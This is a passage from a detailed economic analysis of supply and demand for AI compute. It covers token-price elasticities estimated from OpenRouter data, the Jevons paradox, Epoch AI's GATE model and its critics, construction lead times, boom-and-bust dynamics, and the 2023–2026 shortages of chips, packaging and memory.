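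The weakness is that AI demand also drives memory prices. According to CNAS, AI now accounts for most of the demand for DRAM, the standard working memory in computers. When memory is expensive, demand for compute is therefore often strong for other reasons, and the estimated elasticity will be too low. If the true elasticity is 1 and rents rise by 10% while demand independently rises by 6%, quantity falls by only 4%, and the forecaster wrongly concludes that the elasticity is 0.4.

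A better instrument would use only the part of the memory shortage that started before the boom of 2026. Memory makers cut investment in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money, and those cuts still limited supply in 2026. But this is a single episode that affected every buyer at once, so there is little to compare it with. An earthquake or factory fire would be a clearer cause of a shortage, but there are also few of those to study.

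### How AI use responds to token prices

Tokens offer better evidence of demand than chips because hundreds of models sell at different prices, which sometimes change. Most of the data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to many companies' models. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) estimates that OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's tokens and that developers and sophisticated users are probably overrepresented on it.

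The crudest method is to plot models' use against their prices. *State of AI* (2026) analyzed OpenRouter data and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of about 0.06. This figure is far too low to describe how a buyer responds to a price change, because better models cost more and also attract more users, which hides the effect of price.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) deals with quality by comparing companies that serve the same open-source model at different prices. In its 32,539 daily observations, the elasticity was 0.55 with no allowance for differences between models, and 1.08 when each model was compared only with itself. It was 1.11, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5, in the strictest version, which also allowed for lasting differences between the companies serving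 a model and for daily changes in the model's popularity. Part of this response to price may come from OpenRouter's software, which can choose a provider for the user partly on price.

An elasticity of 1.11 is still too high for the whole market. If one provider raises its price, its customers can move to another that serves the same model, but if every provider raises prices, customers can only pay more or use less AI. Demirer and colleagues therefore concluded that the short-run market elasticity is substantially below 1.

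*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student paper, used instruments instead. It grouped models into 20 products by developer and tier and followed them for 27 weeks. The instruments were measures of the competition each product faced, including the number of rival products and the quality of some of them. More rivals should push a product's price down, but a wave of new models can also attract users directly, in which case the instrument fails.

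The average elasticity for a product was 0.78. The data don't show the size of the potential market, and the average rose to 1.10 when Lisk assumed a smaller one. Lisk's equation also implies a response of about 0.1 when all the products' prices rise together, which is the price coefficient of 0.21 multiplied by the share of the market assumed to lie outside those products. This low figure depends heavily on the assumed share, because Lisk held it at one half in every week.

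A sale in summer 2026 provides a more dramatic test. OpenAI cut the list price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest new model, by about 80% and the price of the mid-range Terra by 20%, and left the price of the top model, Sol, unchanged, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). OpenRouter users paid half these prices for part of July and August. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reported that use of Luna rose 13.8-fold and use of Terra 5.6-fold, compared with 1.11-fold for Sol. With Sol as the control, the implied elasticities are about 1.1 for Luna and 1.8 for Terra.

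Both figures overstate the market's response. The two models gained 7.1 percentage points of token share, of which 5.3 came from rival developers. The models had also launched less than three weeks before the sale, so their use might have grown anyway. After the extra discount ended and prices doubled, average daily use was 38% higher than during the sale. Either the sale had attracted lasting customers or much of the growth had little to do with price.

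Data from outside OpenRouter suggest that some businesses' demand responds weakly to price. Roytburg reported figures from Ramp, which manages corporate spending, showing that the price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in September. Yet the heaviest-spending 1% of firms cut spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. When prices fall, spending falls only if the elasticity is below 1 or demand has dropped for another reason. In this case, employers had begun steering staff towards cheaper models, which lowered the average price and could also have reduced spending.

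Some forecasters simply choose a value for the elasticity of demand. For example, *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) models the energy system and assumes an elasticity between 0.2 and 0.7 for AI computing, on the grounds that compute and electricity are a small part of the value of AI services. Given the estimates above, a range of 0.2 to 1 is reasonable for tokens over a few months. With a supply elasticity of 0.2, a 10% rise in demand raises the price by 27% if the demand elasticity is 0.2, but by about 8% if it is 1.

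### When efficiency raises total compute use

Suppose better software halves the compute needed per token. If the price of tokens also halves and users respond by buying more than twice as many, total compute use rises. Economists use the term rebound effect when extra use offsets some of the savings from efficiency. When extra use more than offsets the savings, as it does here, they call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who described it for coal in 1865.

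If compute is the only cost of a token and its price stays the same, total use rises when the elasticity of demand for tokens, *m*, is greater than 1. In general, an efficiency gain of *x*, measured in logs, shifts the demand for compute by (*m* − 1)·*x*. The supply-and-demand formula then gives

change in compute used = *e*·(*m* − 1)·*x*/(*e* + *m*)

change in price of compute = (*m* − 1)·*x*/(*e* + *m*)

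For a halving of compute per token, this gives:

| Elasticity of demand for tokens | Compute used, if its price stays the same | Compute used, if supply elasticity is 0.2 | Price of compute, if supply elasticity is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −29% | −9% | −39% |
| 1 | No change | No change | No change |
| 1.5 | +41% | +4% | +23% |

When supply is slow to respond, an efficiency gain mainly changes the price of compute. Either way, users get more tokens. The middle row describes a research team with a fixed budget, which uses the same compute as before and runs more experiments with it.

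The short-run estimates point to an elasticity below 1, but the long-run value could be higher because companies need time to find uses for AI, as Demirer and colleagues note, and because cheaper tokens change how people use them. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) splits the elasticity into a scale effect, in which firms do more with AI, and an intensity effect, in which they adopt more elaborate agents that use more tokens. If each effect contributes 0.6, the total elasticity is 1.2, which is enough for the paradox. Borri and colleagues found that the share of OpenRouter's tokens going to requests that use external tools rose from almost nothing in 2024 to about half by April 2026, while the price per token of such requests fell. But better models, rather than lower prices, could explain much of that rise.

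#### DeepSeek in January 2025

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 in reasoning, and DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, cost only about $5.6 million, excluding research and earlier experiments. Many investors nonetheless concluded that AI would need fewer chips. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing nearly $600 billion of its market value.

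Those investors were betting that *m* was below 1. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicted the opposite, citing the Jevons paradox. Over the next two weeks, Alphabet and Amazon announced higher capital spending for 2025 than in 2024, and by 2026 chips were scarce. CNAS concludes that efficiency gains have not reduced total demand for compute.

But the episode doesn't prove that *m* is above 1. H100 rents were at a low in October 2025, nine months after R1, though the arrival of newer chips may explain that. When rents did rise, SemiAnalysis attributed much of the new demand to coding agents and to image and video generators, which would have shifted the demand curve even without R1. Demirer and colleagues also found that most major model releases caused no unusual jump in OpenRouter's total tokens, so any rebound from cheaper models was too slow or too small to stand out from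 the trend.

Wing VC makes a stronger case for a rebound, pointing out that spending on AI grew enormously while the price of a given level of capability fell. But it acknowledges that a mix of revenue, orders and token counts is not a measured demand curve. A planned price increase at Google may provide a cleaner test. According to the software developer Simon Willison, Google scheduled the prices of two Gemini 4 models to double on 1 December 2026. Because Google set the date in advance, a change in demand that week could not have caused the increase.

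## Modelling how fast supply can expand: adjustment costs and lead times

When demand for chips surges, the industry can increase supply only a little in the first month but a great deal within five years. Most AI forecasts cover the years in between, for which one short-run and one long-run elasticity are too crude. Forecasters have two main ways to model how the response builds up, and Epoch AI has tried both. One is an adjustment cost, which lets the industry expand at any speed but makes faster expansion more expensive. The other is a lead time, which is the time from the decision to add capacity to its first useful output.

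### The planner in GATE

*GATE* (2025), by Ege Erdil, Andrei Potlogea and colleagues at Epoch AI, models a feedback loop between investment and automation. Investment buys compute and better algorithms, which let AI systems do more of the tasks that people do now. Automation raises world output, and part of the extra output pays for further investment.

A single imaginary planner decides each year how to divide output among consumption, AI hardware, research on hardware, research on software, and ordinary capital such as buildings, and how to divide compute between training AI systems and running them. It chooses the path that gives a typical household the most valuable consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less. Nobody buys or sells anything, so the model has no explicit prices, but its equation for the cost of hardware implies one.

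Let *Q* be the stock of compute, measured by the operations it can perform in a year. Let *H* be the yearly operations that a dollar of hardware adds, and *i* what the new hardware would cost if there were no adjustment costs. The stock changes according to

d*Q*/d*t* = *i*·*H* − *δ*·*Q*

where *δ* is the share of the stock that wears out each year. Erdil and colleagues set it at 30%, based on how often the 18,688 processors in Titan, an American supercomputer, failed. A better chip design raises *H*, so it improves only new purchases, whereas a better algorithm makes every existing chip more useful at once.

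### What fast expansion costs

To add hardware worth *i*, the planner has to spend more than *i*:

spending = *Q*/(*c*·*a*·*H*) · [(*a*·*i*·*H*/*Q* + 1)^*c* − 1]

Here *a* is a timescale in years. When *a* is larger, costs start to climb at a lower rate of expansion. The exponent *c* (written χ in the paper) determines how steeply they climb.

The equation is easier to read in terms of *x* = *i*·*H*/*Q*, the compute added in a year as a share of the existing stock. Dividing spending by *i* gives the average cost of new compute as a multiple of its cost without frictions:

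cost multiplier = [(*a*·*x* + 1)^*c* − 1]/(*c*·*a*·*x*)

The defaults are *a* = 2 and *c* = 4. If the industry adds half its stock in a year, the multiplier is (2⁴ − 1)/4 = 3.75. If it adds as much as its whole stock, the multiplier is (3⁴ − 1)/8 = 10.

To get a supply curve from this, suppose that competing producers sell at the cost of the last unit they make. Differentiating total spending with respect to the amount of compute added gives

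price = (1/*H*)·(1 + *a*·*x*)^(*c* − 1)

A 1% rise in *x* therefore raises the price by (*c* − 1)·*a*·*x*/(1 + *a*·*x*) percent. The elasticity of supply is the inverse:

elasticity of supply = (1 + *a*·*x*)/[(*c* − 1)·*a*·*x*]

| Compute added in a year, as a share of the stock | Average cost multiplier | Multiplier for the last unit | Elasticity of supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
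| 0.3 | 2.3 | 4.1 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 8 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 10 | 27 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 39 | 125 | 0.42 |

The gap between the two multipliers matters for anyone applying the equation to a market. When *x* is 1, the planner pays the true cost of each unit, which averages 10. Buyers in a competitive market would pay 27 for every unit, and producers would keep the difference as profit.

These elasticities describe newly added compute. Total compute responds less, because most of it may already exist. At *x* = 1, a stock of 1.0 loses 0.3 to wear and gains 1.0 of new compute over a year, ending at about 1.7. New compute makes up 59% of that, so a 1% price rise increases the total by about 0.3% in the first year.

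Supply becomes more flexible as the stock grows. Adding another 1.0 in the second year expands the stock by 59% instead of 100%, and the average multiplier drops from 10 to about 4.5. This is how GATE produces a response that builds over time without an explicit delay. But the mechanism is odd, because it depends on how many chips are already installed rather than on how many factories can make them. A factory that has just produced a million chips can usually make another million next year without paying extra for speed, whereas in GATE even replacing the 30% of chips that wear out costs 2.3 times the frictionless price.

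### Do the defaults fit the growth of AI compute?

The two-year timescale has some evidence behind it. Erdil and colleagues took it from a study of 635 chip factories, which took an average of 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region, to go from construction to production. The exponent is closer to a guess. They used an exponent of 2 for ordinary capital and allowed values from 3 to 5 for the chip supply chain, reasoning that it is harder to expand.

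Within the ranges they suggest (1 to 4 years for *a*), the average multiplier at *x* = 1 varies from 2.3 to 156. The elasticity varies much less, from 1.0 down to 0.3. A forecaster can therefore trust the implied elasticity more than the implied cost.

Observed growth casts doubt on the default adjustment cost. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing at that rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate, which is 0.92 a year in logs. Adding 0.3 to replace worn-out chips makes *x* about 1.2. The default multiplier is then about 14, so a chip that costs $40,000 without frictions would cost more than half a million dollars, far more than anyone paid.

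The equation counts some frictions twice. Erdil and colleagues set *H* using the H100's market price of about $40,000, which buyers paid while the industry was already expanding very fast. That price presumably included part of what it cost producers to expand so quickly.

GATE's defaults match observed growth only because an overstated cost and a very small starting stock roughly cancel. The model starts with 10²⁸ operations a year of compute for running AI, equivalent to roughly 300,000 H100s. Erdil and colleagues reduced this from an estimate ten times larger because AI could not use all the world's compute. With this stock and the default starting investment of $200 billion a year, the cost equation gives an *x* of 1.3, close to the observed figure. But Dean estimated the world's stock at 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025. With that stock, the same spending gives an *x* of 0.29,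 too little even to replace the chips that wear out.

The equation also measures expansion in computing power. If factories make the same number of chips but each chip is twice as fast, *x* doubles and so does the apparent strain on production. Counting only growth in chip area, which Dean put at 1.65-fold a year, lowers *x* to 0.8 and the multiplier to 7.

All this can be repaired by measuring costs relative to the trend. If *x*₀ is the normal rate of additions, the price relative to its trend is

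[(1 + *a*·*x*)/(1 + *a*·*x*₀)]^(*c* − 1)

With *x*₀ = 1.2, producers who add 25% more compute than usual need a price 63% above trend. This version keeps the elasticity of nearly 0.5 without the implausible cost level.

### GATE's results and its critics

When Epoch AI launched the model in March 2025, it reported that automation would raise world economic growth to between 2 and 20 times its usual rate of about 3% a year. It also reported that investment in compute could exceed 10% of world output, about fifty times its level at the time. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) found that, with the model's default settings, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output, and the world economy would grow by 23% in 2027.

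Epoch AI's own researchers don't believe these figures. Potlogea and Ho called the growth forecast "far too aggressive to be plausible". In an Epoch AI essay on lead times, Ho, who helped build GATE, and Yafah Edelman described the $25 trillion as a dubious prediction. Actual capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

These steep adjustment costs limit how much compute the planner gets but don't discourage it from spending. If all $25 trillion went on hardware, spending would be 125 times the starting level but would add only about four times as much compute. The planner still gains, because the world's workers earn around $50 trillion a year and the default model treats full automation as certain. Steep costs also give it a reason to start early, since spreading an expansion over many years is cheaper than rushing it later.

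Potlogea and Ho tried two changes that should reduce investment. Letting AI companies capture only part of the benefit of their research barely changed first-year investment. Adding a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks lowered first-year investment to about 15% of world output, still far above current spending.

The economist Ben Golub, one of two outsiders who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, thought it would become a benchmark and particularly liked its distinction between hardware and software improvements. But he considered some assumptions about adjustment costs controversial and asked for a clearer justification of the formulas. He also noted that a planner makes the same choices as an ideal competitive market, except where the benefits of research spill over to others. The model's lack of buyers and sellers is therefore a smaller problem than it appears,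 provided that AI markets are close to that ideal.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who spent about three hours on his review, thought GATE was better than earlier takeoff models at describing how AI revenue pays for new chip factories. His main objection was that GATE effectively ignores AI systems that outperform people, including the possibility that such systems would build factories faster.

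In the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) each put the chance of 23% growth in 2027 at around one in a thousand. They saw little justification for GATE's rule linking compute to the share of tasks automated. Fradkin would have replaced GATE's detailed account of hardware and software with direct investment in effective compute and a single elasticity.

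Potlogea and Ho defended the model by noting that some critics find it too optimistic and others too conservative. They suggested several reasons why real investment is lower than in the model, such as fear of future taxes or regulation, but could not say which mattered most. They still took the results as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

The model doesn't adequately support that conclusion. Criticism from both sides doesn't show that the answer lies in the middle, and the planner's spending is the least realistic part of GATE. A forecaster who wants only a supply curve can discard the planner, estimate demand from actual budgets and revenue, and keep the corrected cost equation.

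### Lead times from renting chips to building a factory

GATE has no minimum waiting time. A planner willing to pay enough can have a new factory's worth of chips this year. Edelman and Ho (2025) took the opposite approach and estimated how long each kind of expansion takes, leaving out how its cost rises with speed:

| What a developer needs | Size of compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
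| To rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| To buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The investment column shows a developer's total spending on compute, not the price of the item. A developer buying $300 billion of compute would need more chips than existing factories could supply, so someone would have to build new factories.

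Edelman and Ho summarised the table as one extra year of lead time for every tenfold increase in compute. They applied this rule to OpenAI, whose compute was worth over $15 billion in 2025 and was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay it until around 2035.

A five-year delay is plausible, even though growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold steps, because the delays accumulate. Investors who are unsure of the returns finance the expansion one stage at a time, waiting to see what the resulting AI products earn before deciding on the next stage.

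A rough calculation gives the same answer. Each 2.2-fold step in growth normally takes a year and adds about 0.34 years to the lead time. The first step then takes 1.34 years, the second 1.68, and the fifth 2.7. Five steps bring the cluster to nearly $800 billion and take ten years instead of five. If investors committed all the money at the start, the longer lead time would add only about two years, so most of the predicted delay comes from caution about returns.

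Edelman and Ho said their estimate was uncertain. They also put the increase in lead times at eight months per tenfold expansion, instead of a year, and thought four months plausible. By the same rough calculation, eight months would put the trillion-dollar cluster in about 2033 and four months in about 2032. Companies can also move faster than usual. The AI company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while projects of that size typically take up to two years. Developers can apply for permits before they have raised the money, and with better tests of what AI is worth, investors could decide without waiting for a product to earn revenue.

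The slowdown would also reach training compute later than total compute. Edelman and Ho thought developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of the total. Their analysis might be too optimistic, because it leaves out limits such as the time needed to train construction and factory workers.

So far, investors have been less cautious than the essay predicted. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, faster than the 2.2-fold trend that was expected to slow. Across the industry, Epoch AI found signs that growth in new capacity had weakened since 2024, but they were not statistically significant and might reflect a gap between chip generations. The estimates of building times could still be right, since much of the capacity that opened in 2026 was under construction long before then.

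The choice between the two approaches matters most soon after a shock. Suppose demand for new compute rises by 50% and the demand elasticity is 1. With GATE's elasticity of 0.5, producers immediately make about 14% more and the price rises by 31%. With a strict two-year lead time, they make nothing extra for two years and the price rises by 50%. Real supply probably lies between these two cases, because producers can run existing plants harder while they wait for new ones. Edelman and Ho acknowledged that there is little evidence on how much time extra money can save. A forecaster would need that evidence to combine the two approaches.

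### Boom and bust

When new capacity takes time to build, producers have to guess what prices will be when it opens. If they expect today's high price to last, they build too much. The price then falls, they stop building, and the next shortage begins. Economists call this the cobweb model, because on a graph the successive prices and quantities trace a web around the point where the supply and demand curves cross. The classic examples come from farming, where a high price for pigs leads farmers to breed more, and the extra pigs all reach the market together.

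Let *p* be the change in log price in a given period, and suppose that producers choose each period's capacity using the previous period's price. After demand shifts by *d*, the market clears when

*e*·*p*(last period) = *d* − *n*·*p*(this period)

The equilibrium price is *d*/(*e* + *n*), as in the model without delays, but each period's deviation from it is −*e*/*n* times the previous period's. The price therefore alternates between too high and too low. These swings shrink if *e* is smaller than *n* and grow if it is larger.

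The table shows a 35% rise in demand (0.3 in logs) with *e* = 0.8 and *n* = 1. Each period is as long as the lead time.

| Period | Price | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +35% | No change |
| 2 | +6% | +27% |
| 3 | +29% | +5% |
| 4 | +10% | +22% |
| Eventually | +18% | +14% |

Unlike pigs, chip factories last for many years. Producers who overbuild can leave factories partly idle but can't recover what they spent, so a glut may last much longer than one period. But demand for compute has been growing fast enough that it could absorb a modest glut quickly. If demand grows 2.5-fold a year, it catches up with 27% excess capacity in about three months.

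The greater danger is that demand growth slows while factories are under construction. Suppose producers need two years to build and have planned for demand to grow 2.5-fold a year, but it grows only 1.5-fold. After two years they can make 6.25 times as much as at the start, but buyers want only 2.25 times as much at the planned price. With a demand elasticity of 1, the price would have to be 64% lower than planned for producers to sell everything they can make. With a one-year lead time, it would have to be only 40% lower.

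Booms and busts of this kind depend on producers making mistakes. If producers understood that their competitors were also building, they would expect the high price to fall and would order only as much capacity as the market could absorb. The price would then fall straight from its peak to its long-run level when the new plants opened. Long-term contracts reduce these mistakes because they let producers know what customers will buy later. Duplicate orders make mistakes more likely because they make demand look higher than it is.

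### The value of waiting

Producers who remember past gluts have good reason to hesitate. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on when companies should adopt AI, summarises a general result from real options theory. A company should usually require more than a small expected profit before making an irreversible investment with uncertain returns.

Suppose a company can build a factory for $10 billion. Once running, the factory will be worth either $16 billion or $6 billion, with equal probability, and the company will learn which in a year. Building now has an expected profit of $1 billion. If the company waits, it can choose to build only in the good case, for an expected profit of $3 billion, or about $2.7 billion today at a 10% interest rate. Waiting is better by about $1.7 billion, even though building now is profitable on average.

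The example assumes that the owner loses nothing by waiting a year. In a shortage, a factory that opens a year sooner may earn a great deal, and if those extra earnings are worth more than $1.7 billion, the owner should build now. A customer can also change the decision by sharing the risk. If the customer guarantees that the factory will be worth at least $10 billion, building now has an expected profit of $3 billion, slightly more than waiting.

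Supply elasticity depends on how confident producers are. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites evidence that uncertainty makes investment less responsive when adjustment is costly or hard to reverse.

A company can usually invest in stages. It can buy land, get permits or build the shell of a factory first, and order the expensive machines later. The tenfold stages in Edelman and Ho's essay have a similar purpose. But waiting has value only if the company can still invest later. A chipmaker that gives up its place in the queue for machines may not be able to get it back, and in that case the simple calculation overstates the value of waiting.

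*AI for AI* (2026) combines many of these elements in a model of power supply for data centres. An owner of power plants decides how intensively to add capacity without knowing when each project will finish or how fast data centres' demand will grow. Supply and demand then set the price of electricity. A chip forecaster could use the same structure, replacing a single lead time with a probability distribution of completion dates and making producers' investment depend on the prices they expect when the new capacity opens.

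## Measuring how chip and memory supply responds

The AI chip shortages since 2023 provide some of the numbers needed to model adjustment costs and lead times. The binding constraint has moved between advanced packaging (mostly TSMC's CoWoS), high-bandwidth memory (HBM, made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron), and wafers, the silicon discs that TSMC prints with circuits and then cuts into processors.

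### A shortage that moved

CNAS dates the first shortage, in packaging, to 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks later shortages by estimating how much of each component went to the four leading American AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon). These companies took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in late 2024 and early 2025, but their share fell to 80–85% as TSMC expanded. HBM then became the tighter limit, and the four took nearly all of it in the second half of 2025. They used only about 11% of the most advanced wafers in 2024 and 2025, but by 2026 these wafers were scarce too.

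The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase, and its share of component costs rose from half at the start of 2024 to two thirds by the end of 2025. One reason is that newer chips carry more memory, with 288 gigabytes of HBM in Nvidia's B300 compared with 141 in the older H200. Spending depends on both price and quantity, so these totals don't show how much supply responded.

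The shares can mislead too, because few companies outside AI buy HBM or CoWoS packaging, so AI's share of them would be high even in a glut. New American export controls, which cut off Chinese buyers of HBM, also caused part of the jump in early 2025. Better evidence of scarcity is that all three memory makers had effectively sold out, and that large customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. The shares do measure how much AI companies could gain by outbidding other industries, which is very little in packaging but a great deal in wafers.

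### What relieved each shortage

Packaging recovered fastest. TSMC doesn't publish its capacity, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* collects analysts' estimates:

| End of year | CoWoS capacity (wafers a month) | Growth over the year, at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | × 2.6 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | × 1.9 |
| 2026 | 90,000–110,000 | × 1.4 |

A nearly fivefold expansion of packaging capacity eased the shortage in about two years, from 2023 to 2025. Packaging is relatively cheap to expand. According to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC planned to put 70% to 80% of its 2026 capital budget into advanced manufacturing processes and 10% to 20% into packaging, testing and several smaller items combined.

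TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told analysts on the same call in July 2026 that packaging supply was again tight enough to limit customers' growth. He welcomed a rival packaging technology because it would let TSMC sell more wafers.

TSMC first increased wafer output by using idle machines. Its most contested production lines use the 3-nanometre (3 nm) process, which Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are all adopting for new AI chips. CNAS reports that these lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and near or above 100% from late 2025, partly because TSMC delayed maintenance. Epoch AI estimates that their output rose 64%, from 244,000 wafers in the first quarter of 2025 to 400,000 in the fourth. Going from 70% to 100% of capacity would alone raise output by 43%, so most of the increase probably came from existing machines. These lines now have no idle capacity left, so an elasticity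 estimated from 2025 would be too high for 2026.

HBM supply has not recovered. Memory makers can convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, but HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte, so converting them creates a shortage of ordinary DRAM. Customers have started to use less HBM per chip instead. In *需求是供应的两倍*, 董's account of SK Hynix's October 2026 call, the company's managers discussed customers that want HBM stacks of eight layers instead of twelve. The same number of memory dies then fills 50% more stacks, so a designer can build more AI chips.

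### Why chipmakers held back

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, carmakers and electronics companies cancelled chip orders because they expected a recession. When their sales recovered, chipmakers had already given the capacity to other customers. CNAS cites an estimate that the resulting shortage cost the car industry $210 billion in 2021. Chipmakers then expanded, but many customers had placed duplicate orders to make sure they got enough. Real demand was much lower than the orders suggested, and chipmakers were left with idle factories and heavy losses. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* puts memory inventories in early 2023 at 31 weeks' worth.

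Memory makers have repeatedly overbuilt in the way the cobweb model describes. This helped reduce the industry from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three main ones today. AI developers now want these survivors to expand quickly.

As a result, TSMC and the large memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT set off the AI boom in late 2022. TSMC's capital spending didn't pass its earlier peak until 2025, according to SemiAnalysis figures in The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. Because factories take so long to build, these decisions largely determined how many chips the industry could make in 2026. A forecaster watching capital spending in 2024 could have predicted the shortage.

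Duplicate orders are still a problem. Wei told analysts that each customer's forecast was honest but that "all the truth together is not a truth". Every customer plans to grow aggressively, and they can't all succeed. TSMC therefore discounts the total and checks whether customers' data centres are being built, so that its chips don't end up in storage. In memory, CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* describes reports of hoarding by everyone from street traders to major manufacturers.

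This makes order books poor evidence of demand. SK Hynix's managers said in October that customers were requesting more than twice what the company could supply. But a customer who expects to receive half of any order has a reason to ask for double. If every customer did so, requests would be twice supply even when real demand equalled supply. SK Hynix now takes deposits on its long-term contracts, which makes exaggeration expensive. TSMC's estimate is more persuasive than raw orders because the company checked data centres, power supplies and customers' finances and still found that demand exceeded supply, as 박 reported in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (2026).

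### Investment since the shortage began

TSMC started 2026 with a capital budget of $52–56 billion and raised it in July to $60–64 billion. It also announced another $100 billion for factories in Arizona, bringing the total there to $265 billion, but gave no firm timetable. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the schedule would depend on the market, so the announced spending is not a reliable guide to upcoming capacity. In October the company raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth to 44% but did not change its capital budget (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026).

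The dates when new factories open are more informative about supply. TSMC's dates come from the October call, as 张 reported it in *台积电法说会*. SK Hynix's come from 董 and from *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* by 권 and 박 (2026), and Micron's come from Supply Chain Connect's *AI Boom Drives a Memory Shortage*.

| Company | Expansion | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | M15X factory reaches full capacity | End of 2026 |
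| TSMC | 3 nm factory in Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| TSMC | 3 nm factory in Arizona | Third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC | Yearly capacity for the newer 2 nm process more than doubles | 2027 |
| SK Hynix | First factory at Yongin starts up | 2027 |
| Micron | New memory factories | 2027–2028 |
| TSMC | Another 3 nm factory in Tainan | First half of 2028 |
| TSMC | 3 nm factory in Japan | 2028 |

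TSMC announced the second Tainan factory in October 2026, 15 to 20 months before it should start volume production. That is less than the two to four years CNAS gives for a new advanced factory. TSMC already knows the process and the location, and it may have begun work before the announcement, so 15 to 20 months is probably close to the shortest possible lead time. TSMC said it normally stops adding capacity to a process once it has reached its target. It has now made an exception for 3 nm, which is the kind of change described in the Lucas critique.

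Even so, TSMC told analysts that its total capacity has historically grown by only about 5% to 9% a year, and that most new capacity will now go to advanced processes. It expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026.

Chipmakers also depend on their own suppliers. In June, Wei said TSMC was short of equipment because the equipment makers lacked components (Wang, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, 2026). In July, TSMC's finance chief foresaw no bottleneck in its expansion, but in October the company still described equipment as tight. An analyst on the July call said that ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, had just announced more capacity for 2028. If so, even a chipmaker willing to pay more may not be able to add many of these machines before 2028.

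SK Hynix expects to spend much more in 2027 than in 2026, but it is limiting its risk. It is constructing factory buildings earlier than planned, but opening the clean rooms (the dust-free halls where it makes chips) in phases and installing machines only as demand requires. Investing in stages, in line with real options theory, should make memory supply more elastic from about 2027.

But more factories won't bring a proportional increase in memory. SK Hynix's managers warned that HBM needs more production steps and resources, and that finer circuits no longer raise output as much as they used to. Competition may help increase supply. The research firm Bernstein, cited by 권 and 박, estimates that Samsung probably overtook SK Hynix in HBM sales in the third quarter of 2026.

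### Outbidding phones and PCs

While the industry was slow to build, AI companies could still get many more chips by taking wafers and memory from other buyers. The gain depends on AI's share of the market, *σ*. Suppose the price rises by 1%. Producers make *e*% more. Other buyers, who use a share 1 − *σ* of the total, cut their purchases by *n*%, where *n* is now their own elasticity of demand. This frees (1 − *σ*)·*n*% of total output. AI companies can therefore buy an extra amount equal to *e* + (1 − *σ*)·*n* percent of the total. Dividing by *σ* expresses this as a percentage of what they bought before:

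elasticity of supply facing AI buyers = [*e* + (1 − *σ*)·*n*]/*σ*

This is the single-buyer formula from the first section, except that *n* now describes only the buyers outside AI. The table uses illustrative values of 0.1 for *e* and 0.5 for *n*. The last two columns assume that AI companies' demand doubles and has an elasticity of 1, and they account for the resulting rise in AI's share.

| AI's share | Elasticity facing AI buyers | Quantity AI buyers get if their demand doubles | Price |
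|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 5 | × 1.72 | × 1.16 |
| 60% | 0.5 | × 1.23 | × 1.63 |
| 86% | 0.2 | × 1.11 | × 1.80 |

The factories are equally slow to expand in every row. When AI companies' share is small, they can grow by 72% with little effect on the price, but when it is large, most of their extra spending goes on higher prices.

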